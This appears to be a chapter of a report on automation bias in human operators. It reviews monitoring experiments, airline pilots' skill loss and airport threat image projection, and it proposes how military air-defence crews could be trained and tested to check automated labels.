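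## Returning to manual control: monitoring experiments and airline pilots

Unlike the training methods described so far, manual practice turns the automation off for a while. Its supporters hope that operators will keep the skill they need if the automation fails, and will check it more closely once it is back on.

A researcher can test whether manual practice preserves a skill by removing the aid and seeing how well people cope, but testing whether practice improves checking requires leaving the aid on, making it fail and counting who notices. Writers often treat the two kinds of evidence as one. For instance, *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies for the claim that shifting tasks between people and computers as conditions change improves performance and awareness, reduces workload and maintains skills. One of the seven is a 1996 experiment on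 how well people notice automation failures, which is evidence about checking rather than about maintaining skills.

### Ten minutes by hand

Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America ran the 1996 experiment on a desktop flight simulator developed at NASA. Participants kept a marker on a target, balanced the fuel in their tanks and watched for engine malfunctions. In some sessions the computer monitored the engine gauges for them, but it missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

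The group had already found that people monitor automation poorly. The results appear in a US Navy collection edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. Participants caught over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without help, but only about 32% of those the computer missed. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots also got worse, from about 70% to 55%. Participants missed malfunctions because they had stopped looking closely enough, not because they lacked skill, since they had already shown that they could spot them.

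Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether a short period of manual control would restore participants' attention. Participants flew three half-hour sessions. One group left the gauges to the computer throughout. Another took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned them to the computer. In a third group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly had to take over the gauges.

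Morrison's collection gives the numbers for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the malfunctions that the computer missed. In the ten minutes after the manual spell, the two groups that had the option of manual work caught about 60%, and the control group caught about 30%. The gap narrowed over the 40 minutes after the manual spell. Experienced pilots who had a manual spell also caught more failures than pilots who had none.

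The samples were very small. In each ten-minute period, the computer dealt with 14 of 16 malfunctions and left two for the participant. If the researchers divided the 18 people evenly, each group of six had only 12 malfunctions to catch in ten minutes, so 60% is about seven caught and 30% is about four. The improvement was statistically significant over the whole period after the manual spell, which is better evidence than any single ten minutes.

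In a follow-up, participants took manual control of the gauges twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their detection stayed above its earlier level. Parasuraman's group hoped that repeated periods of manual control could sustain monitoring indefinitely, but the follow-up lasted only two hours.

It is also unclear what produced the gain. A tone and an on-screen message announced the change to manual control, while the comparison group worked without interruption. Working manually may have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or the interruption alone may have made them more alert. A group that was interrupted but did no manual work would have separated these explanations. If the interruption was enough, a crew could get the same benefit from a break or a change of seats while still using the aid.

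Every failure in these experiments was a malfunction that the computer had missed, so participants improved at avoiding omission errors. They were never given a wrong recommendation to accept or reject. In the Berlin experiments, people who became more watchful for missed faults still accepted wrong diagnoses. Periods of manual control may therefore help a crew notice an aircraft the system has not flagged without making the crew more likely to question a "hostile" label.

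### Why manual training beforehand did not help

Ten minutes by hand improves checking, but doubling manual practice before the watch from 30 to 60 minutes did not clearly improve it further. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews experiments that compared the two practice times on the same simulator. Participants practised all three tasks by hand, then worked with the computer monitoring the gauges. The 60-minute group was no less complacent. In a later study with the same comparison, the 60-minute group caught slightly more failures, but the difference was not significant.

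More practice with the automation running did not help either. In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of this practice. The groups then caught 49% and 51% of the failures, respectively. The reported F statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the extra half hour from about 8 percentage points worse to 11 better, so the experiment rules out a gain as large as the one after a period of manual control. Whether the computer's reliability was constant mattered much more. People caught 41% of failures when its reliability stayed at 87.5%, and 59% when it alternated between 87.5% and 56%.

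The researchers had told these 80 participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, although they also had to catch any failures. That instruction probably lowered detection in every group. It also made the task more like work at a real console, where an operator with an automated system usually has other things to do.

None of these studies had a group with no practice, so they show only that a second half hour of practice adds little to the first. Their results fit Parasuraman's if the effect of manual work on attention wears off quickly. His participants had also practised by hand at the start, but within 20 minutes of switching to automation they were missing most failures. If the effect does fade that quickly, morning training of any length would do little for a crew's attention in the afternoon, but a spell of manual work during the watch might help.

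### Too much switching, and who decides

Switching a task between a person and a computer does little harm to performance if it does not happen too often. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, 24 people did a task by hand for ten minutes, gave it to the computer for ten and then took it back. They performed about as well after the automated period as before it. The test was small, and ten minutes was evidently too short for skill to fade.

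In a further experiment, participants or the computer switched the steering task to automatic between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Preliminary results suggested that performance worsened as the number of switches rose, but worsened less when people controlled the switching themselves. That is a reason to let a crew choose when to work by hand. But in another experiment in the same collection, tired participants who were managing their fuel badly seldom turned on the automation that would have helped them. A crew left to choose might choose badly at four in the morning, when the choice matters most, so a commander would do better to set a schedule and let the crew postpone a manual spell if the sky is busy.

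### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

The monitoring experiments lasted a couple of hours, so they can't show how years of using automation affect a skill. Airline pilots are a better test because they use automation for most of their careers and must still be able to fly without it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours each, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and navigates along it.

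The researchers tested hand-flying by turning off the autopilot and then the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. They tested navigation by taking away the flight management computer, so pilots had to find their way with radio beacons and a paper chart. A colleague in the other seat carried out routine orders but offered no advice.

| Task without the automation that usually does it | Errors |
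|---|---|
| Hold the assigned course while arriving | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Hold the assigned altitude while arriving | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Hold the assigned speed while arriving | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off the approach | 6 of 16 (38%) |
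| Identify the point at which to break off | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, and they still knew how to work the beacon equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four of the 16 pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and only one completed the navigation test without an error.

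The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and made an altimeter give false readings. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Five of those 12 never compared it with the other altimeters, and the other seven may have done so only after an alarm warned them that they had strayed. When the researchers corrupted every airspeed reading, 15 pilots slowed until the control column shook to warn of a stall, and half of them set it off four times or more.

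An older experiment, which grounded pilots for four months, also found that their hand-eye skills lasted while their mental skills declined. Casner and colleagues think that automation produces this pattern even in pilots who fly every week. But they tested each pilot once and had no comparison group of pilots who had used less automation. They infer a loss because the pilots said they had trained thoroughly in these skills early in their careers and had hardly practised them since. Some of the pilots may never have been much better than they were when tested.

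Seven pilots said their airline's refresher courses at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three instrument failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that such courses repeat a few familiar failures. Hawley's team had made the same criticism of Patriot exercises.

Attention predicted performance better. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the correlation could be anywhere from weak to strong.

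Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots who follow the flight closely while the computer navigates may keep their navigation skill without turning the computer off. If so, checking the automation is practice, and training operators to check it more would also slow the loss of skill. But a pilot who was distracted during the test would also have made more errors, however closely they had followed earlier flights. The researchers doubt whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

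### Rules that count inactivity

American rules on recent flying experience reflect the older finding that mental skills fade first. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot without passengers may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but a pilot who flies by instruments, which takes more mental work, may stop for no more than six months.

Such limits don't account for the effect of automation, because the pilots it affects still fly regularly. The 16 pilots in the simulator had flown an average of 623 hours each in the previous year, but none had practised navigating by radio beacon. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, but little research on whether they were losing their manual skills.

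Armed forces that count an operator's hours at the console would miss the problem in the same way. A battery commander could log the identifications each operator made without seeing the system's label, and would probably find that some experienced operators had made none for months.

Eleven of the 16 pilots said they sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp but left the flight director on. Only two ever turned off the flight director as well. Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand with the flight director on probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, since the pilot only follows the computer's cues.

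Patriot's semi-automatic mode has a similar weakness. The operator authorises each shot but still sees the computer's label, so they get very little practice in identifying tracks themselves. For the same reason, the Weapon Safe control that the Army added after 2003 gives operators a veto but doesn't make them better at classifying tracks. To practise identification, a crew has to work with the labels hidden.

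### What manual work would cost a crew

Manual spells during a live watch may cause more missed malfunctions than they prevent. In Parasuraman's experiment, participants watching the gauges by hand would have missed about four of 16 malfunctions in ten minutes, if they did as well as in the earlier study. With the computer on the gauges, a participant and the computer together missed about 1.3, so the manual spell added about 2.7 misses. Over the next 40 minutes the computer missed eight malfunctions, and the participant caught 62% of them instead of 35%, or about 2.2 more. If all malfunctions are equally serious, the manual spell did slightly more harm than good. The balance is worse with a more reliable aid, because switching it off adds more misses and there are fewer errors for an alert operator to catch afterwards.

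A crew can avoid that loss by practising on a simulator or recorded data, but this takes extra time. If a battery has four crews and must fill 21 eight-hour shifts a week, each crew works 5.25 shifts. Adding one shift a week of identifying tracks by hand raises that to 6.25, about 19% more, and a unit already short of sleep may be worse off. Casner and colleagues mention good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain the mental skills of flying. An hour on a desktop trainer might therefore give much of the benefit of a full shift in the van, although nobody has shown this for identifying aircraft.

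Another way would be to hide the labels from one operator during a quiet part of the watch while a colleague at the next console still sees them. The first operator would identify each track from its speed, height, route and IFF reply, and the two would then compare answers. If they disagreed, they would have time to check the track again. The system would keep running, so the crew would lose none of its protection. However, this takes up an operator whom a busy crew needs elsewhere, and because people worked alone in Parasuraman's experiments, we can't tell from them how well it would work.

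Operators should practise the skills that fade. If soldiers are like the pilots, they will remember how to work the console but are more likely to lose track of which aircraft are still out, or to fail to notice that a label and a flight plan disagree. A manual exercise should therefore last long enough for the operator to build up a picture of the airspace and keep it current, and should include a few failures that the operator has not met before. Evidence from sixteen airline pilots is a slim basis for designing an air-defence course, but it suggests that practising only button sequences would train the skill least at risk.

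### When nobody can do the job by hand

Manual practice makes sense only if the operator could do the job unaided. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for that, so even an operator who practised by hand every week would have to rely on the automatic mode in a real attack. Crews can instead practise the decisions around that mode, such as judging when the airspace is too full of friendly aircraft to leave the system in automatic, and working out what each launcher setting will do. The F-18 shootdown in 2003 followed from a mistake about what a launcher setting would do in automatic mode.

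Intelligence staffs have a different problem, since a person can assess a target by hand but not at the speed their software has made normal. Judging by the comparison with the targeting cell of 2003, 20 people who lost the Maven software could do only about one-hundredth of their usual work. Suppose each analyst spent an hour of every eight-hour shift building one target file from the original sources, without seeing the software's recommendation. The analysts would keep up their judgment of sources, and the commander would get 20 independent files a day to compare with the software's answers. But if Maven failed during a campaign, or the staff found its recommendations unreliable, the commander would still have to abandon about 99 targets in every 100 or bring in far more people.

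## How long the effects last

How often an army should repeat training in checking automated aids depends on how quickly the effect fades. No published study appears to have measured this by testing people's checking at the end of training against automation bias and again weeks or months later. In the experiments on failure exposure, the longest gap between training and testing is one week, in the study of 45 people who trained with reliable or faulty automation. The Berlin students faced the test failures within hours of the training failures, and the French aircrew flew again after 24 hours. Longer studies are rare partly because researchers have to bring the same people back months later.

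The closest evidence comes from research on how people forget skills and on training against other biases. Training against over-trust may also fade in a way that neither body of research covers, because operators go back to a system that is nearly always right and learn again, with each correct output, that checking was unnecessary.

### Skills that nobody practises

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. The average loss was 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then perform worse than about 92% of trainees did at the end of the course.

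Skill faded more on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that demand speed. Comparing a label with a flight plan is a mental task that demands accuracy, so skill at it probably fades sooner. The airline pilots who could still fly by hand but lost track of their position fit this pattern.

The studies with long gaps may have tested different tasks from those with short gaps, so the figure of 1.4 does not describe how one skill declines over time. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers 111 results relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of 0.38. The loss was 0.08 after gaps of less than a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 after longer ones, but it did not rise steadily with the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) collects 1,344 results on procedures that involve movement,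 and criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps. An army can expect its crews to lose a good deal of their skill within a year, but it can't use these averages to decide when to schedule a refresher course.

There is less evidence on soldiers. Rigg and colleagues (1982) wrote that people, including astronauts, chemical operators and Army riflemen, forget many procedures to a significant degree within a few weeks. A rifleman's procedure is mostly physical, so operators might sooner forget a check that depends on comparing sources.

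Longer initial training may reduce the need for refreshers. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes an experiment in which people learned a tracking task and later rehearsed it. Rehearsing the whole task worked best for people who had trained for up to five days. After eight days of training, rehearsing parts of the task worked best, and after ten days rehearsal made no difference. A related experiment on a procedure found that how well the steps fit together matters more when training is short. A crew that gets only a two-day course would therefore do better with three checks in an obvious order than with a list of ten.

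### Lessons against other biases

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether one lesson could reduce biases such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some people watched a video, and others played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. They reported that the games cut bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos cut it by at least 19% both times. The games may have lost about a quarter of their effect, but this estimate is rough because the figures are minimums for several biases. People also improved on kinds of problems that the lessons had not taught.

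Those tests measured how people answered questions about bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge ran a more realistic test in 2019 with 290 graduate students, who solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the training. The timetable put the training before the case for some students and after it for others. *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (Bownds, 2019) reports that the trained students were 29% less likely to choose the worse solution, the one that confirmed the obvious hypothesis. *Debiasing Your Decisions*, from the Association for Psychological Science, adds that the effect was as strong in students who had trained 43 days or more earlier as in those who had trained 11 days earlier.

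This is encouraging, because the test came without warning and resembled real work. But Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, write that most earlier attempts at such training had limited success, and that the reductions in bias were fairly modest in size and duration.

The students also had an advantage over a missile crew, because nothing they experienced between the lesson and the case suggested that the lesson was unnecessary. A crew that has learned to doubt its console goes back to work the next day and finds that the console is right.

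### How a reliable system undoes the training

Manzey and colleagues describe this process as a feedback loop. Each correct output raises the operator's trust, so the operator checks a little less carefully. When nothing goes wrong, the operator is rewarded for saving effort and makes the next check even shorter. They compare this with the earlier concept of "learned carelessness". When the aid fails, a second loop begins that lowers trust and leads the operator to check more again. They expected failures to have much stronger effects than correct outputs, but a good system produces far more correct outputs.

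To see how fast the first loop could run, suppose a trainee saw two wrong labels in ten during the course, the failure rate in one Berlin experiment, and estimates the aid's error rate as the share of wrong labels among all those seen so far. The estimate is 20% when the course ends. In the earlier example of an aid in blowing dust, acting on a wrong label loses 100 units and a check loses 8, so checking is worthwhile only while the estimate is above 8%. The estimate falls to 8% after 15 more correct labels (2 ÷ 25). At 50 labels a shift, the trainee would stop checking during the first shift back at work.

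People don't keep such a tally, and they probably give a remembered failure too much weight. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that the Berlin students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one failure, but the students' checking stayed high.

The students' errors are only weak evidence that the effect of an early failure fades. Among students who had seen an early failure, none of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis that came after 5 correct ones, and 2 of 22 followed one that came after 20. Both errors would fall among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses about one time in four by chance alone. Among students who had seen no early failure, more followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones (6 of 22) than after 20 (3 of 22). In the research group's other 2012 experiment, students checked less as the session went on, but the readings they dropped were mostly useful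 rather than essential.

Manzey and colleagues warn that such effects usually develop over months and years, while laboratory studies have to produce them in a few hours. A crew that handles 50 labels a shift, five shifts a week, would see 6,500 labels in six months, more than 300 times the longest run of correct diagnoses that participants saw in Berlin.

Results from other experiments differ on how quickly trust returns. In *How Can I Trust You?*, an experiment on automated driving, 20 people trusted the automation less after its first failure, but their trust was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse* describes a study in which people did not regain their trust as the automation improved from 50% to 100% reliability. Automation that starts out wrong half the time may convince people that it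 is useless, but a weapon system that is right from the first day will not give them that impression. Both studies concern how people felt about the automation, which in Berlin was a poor guide to how much people checked it.

An experiment on a simulated industrial process suggests that how reliable the automation is now matters more than how reliable it was in training. Forty people trained for three hours with automation that was right either every time or half the time. This difference had little effect on their performance or complacency in a later two-and-a-half-hour test, but people did become complacent when the automation in the test was highly reliable.

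Regular use of a good aid does not seem to teach people to manage without it either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were true. A chatbot's help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Their accuracy on other items, which they judged alone later in the same session, fell over the four weeks. They had mostly recovered by the start of the next session, so the chatbot did not clearly damage their judgment, but they gained no lasting skill from it. The study did not train anyone to check the chatbot.

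Training can wear off because operators forget it or because they come to trust the automation again, and the two call for different refresher schedules. Operators forget when they are not practising, so that risk grows in barracks. Their trust returns with each correct output from the system, so it may return fastest on a busy deployment, where the crew uses the procedure every day and never finds an error. Refreshers scheduled only by the calendar would not account for that use.

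Some of the decline in checking is also appropriate. If the aid errs in 1% of uses, experience will correct a trainee who leaves the course believing the figure is 20%. The danger is that the operator also stops checking under jamming, when a check is far more useful. Operators need to remember when the aid becomes unreliable, and a quiet watch gives them no evidence to confirm or correct what they believe about that.

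### False threats in airport X-ray images

Airport screeners have a similar problem because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener notices the threat and presses a button, the display reveals that it was artificial. If the screener passes the bag, the software reports the miss.

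Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bag in a million holds a real bomb and a screener looks at 600 bags a shift. The screener would see a bomb about once every 1,700 shifts, or more than seven years. If the software inserts a threat image into one bag in a hundred, the screener sees six a shift, and looking carefully is rewarded every day.

The airport also learns how well each screener is doing. Over 20 shifts a screener would see 120 artificial threats, and catching 96 of them would mean a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 86%. A supervisor could see within a month or two whether a screener's attention was slipping. Real errors are too rare for any armed force to collect comparable figures on its operators.

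Finding out whether screeners catch more real bombs is much harder. On the same invented figures, an airport that screens ten million bags a year would have ten bombs to count, too few to compare one year with another. It could send testers through with dummy weapons, but it would need to test checkpoints with and without the software to see what difference the software made.

Inserted threats also change what screeners expect. On these figures, artificial bombs outnumber real ones by 10,000 to one, so a screener who sees a bomb has good reason to think it is a test. This does little harm at an airport, because the screener presses the same button either way and the display immediately shows whether the bomb was a test. Screeners who expect a threat every hundred bags may stop more innocent passengers. If there are few images, screeners may also learn to recognise them, as Patriot trainees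 learned to recognise scenarios after about three uses.

### Staged errors on a live weapons console

The equivalent on a weapons console would be to insert a false hostile track among the real ones. That would be dangerous, since the Patriot shootdown of the Navy F-18 began with a false missile track. Changing the label on a real aircraft would be even more dangerous, and a data link could pass the false label to other units that didn't know about the test.

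Engineers could build a lock that blocks any launch at an inserted track, but it would have to be extremely reliable. If 50 batteries each inserted one false track a day and crews tried to fire at a fifth of those tracks, the lock would have to work 3,650 times a year. If it failed once in 10,000 attempts, one of the batteries would fire at nothing about once every three years. The lock must also never block a shot at a real missile.

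Even a perfect lock would not stop crews from doubting real attacks, so the training would produce the algorithm aversion it is supposed to avoid. If a battery meets one inserted track a day and one real attack a year, a track that looks hostile is 365 times as likely to be a test as a real attack. An airport screener can resolve that doubt by pressing a button, but a missile crew may have less than a minute to resolve it.

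It would be safer to stage the errors on a console that has no connection to the launchers or the data link, using recorded data from the battery's own sector. Crews could use it once during each week of duty. They would know they were in an exercise, so they would probably check more than on a real watch, but they would not know which exercises contained a wrong label. Between exercises, an instructor could pick a few real tracks from the last watch and ask the operator what evidence supported each label. These reviews put no false data on anyone's screen, and they make operators answer for their checks on correct labels, which may be the only kind they see for months.

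### A trial that would measure fading

To find out how long the effects of such training last, an army could randomly assign crews to the normal course or to the same course with failure exposure and verification drills added. Both groups would hear the same warning that the aid can err. During routine simulator exercises one, three and six months after the course, instructors would insert an unannounced wrong "hostile" label and count how many people in each group accepted it. They would also count how often each group rejected correct labels.

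The number of people depends on how large an effect the army wants to detect. Suppose that 40% of people accept the wrong label after the normal course and that the army wants to notice if the new course cuts this to 20%. A standard formula gives the number for each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each group therefore needs about 80 people at each test. The 40% of soldiers assumed to make the error after the normal course is a guess based on laboratory studies, where between a fifth and three-quarters of people followed wrong advice. If the share is 20% and the new course halves that, each group needs about 200.

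Crew members watch the same screens and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent. Suppose a trial would need 80 people in each group if errors were independent. With three-person crews and a correlation of 0.3 between members' errors, it needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many, or about 128 in each group. If crew members always err together, each crew counts as one person, so each group needs 80 crews, or 240 people.

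Testing the same crews three times would spoil the comparison because, as Bahner and colleagues found, a single failure during a test can teach the comparison group about as much as the training did. If a crew from the normal course accepts a wrong label at one month and learns of the mistake, it has had failure exposure before the test at three months. The two groups would then look alike even if the new course's effect had not faded. The Army would do better to test each crew only once, on a randomly assigned date. With two courses and three dates, that makes six groups of 128, or about 770 people. Soldiers also move on quickly, so if a quarter of them leave within six months, the groups due for the last test would have to start with about 170.

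A trial of that size could show whether the new course still has a large effect after six months, but not how quickly the effect shrinks. Suppose the benefit falls from 20 percentage points at one month to 10 at six. With 80 independent people per group, the six-month test would detect the remaining benefit only about one time in four, so a commander could easily conclude that the training had worn off. To show that the benefit had halved, the army would need about 670 people in each of four groups, nearly 2,700 in all, before allowing for people in the same crew performing alike.

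Recording what operators check is an easier way to follow the decline. If the simulator logs which evidence each operator opens before accepting a label, every exercise yields dozens of observations without planted errors, which themselves teach the crew something. Planted errors would still be necessary, because the logs would not catch operators who open the right page without taking it in, as some Berlin students did. Some exercises should take place in clear conditions and others under heavy jamming. A crew that checks less in clear conditions may only have learned how good its aid is, but a crew that also checks less under jamming needs the course again.
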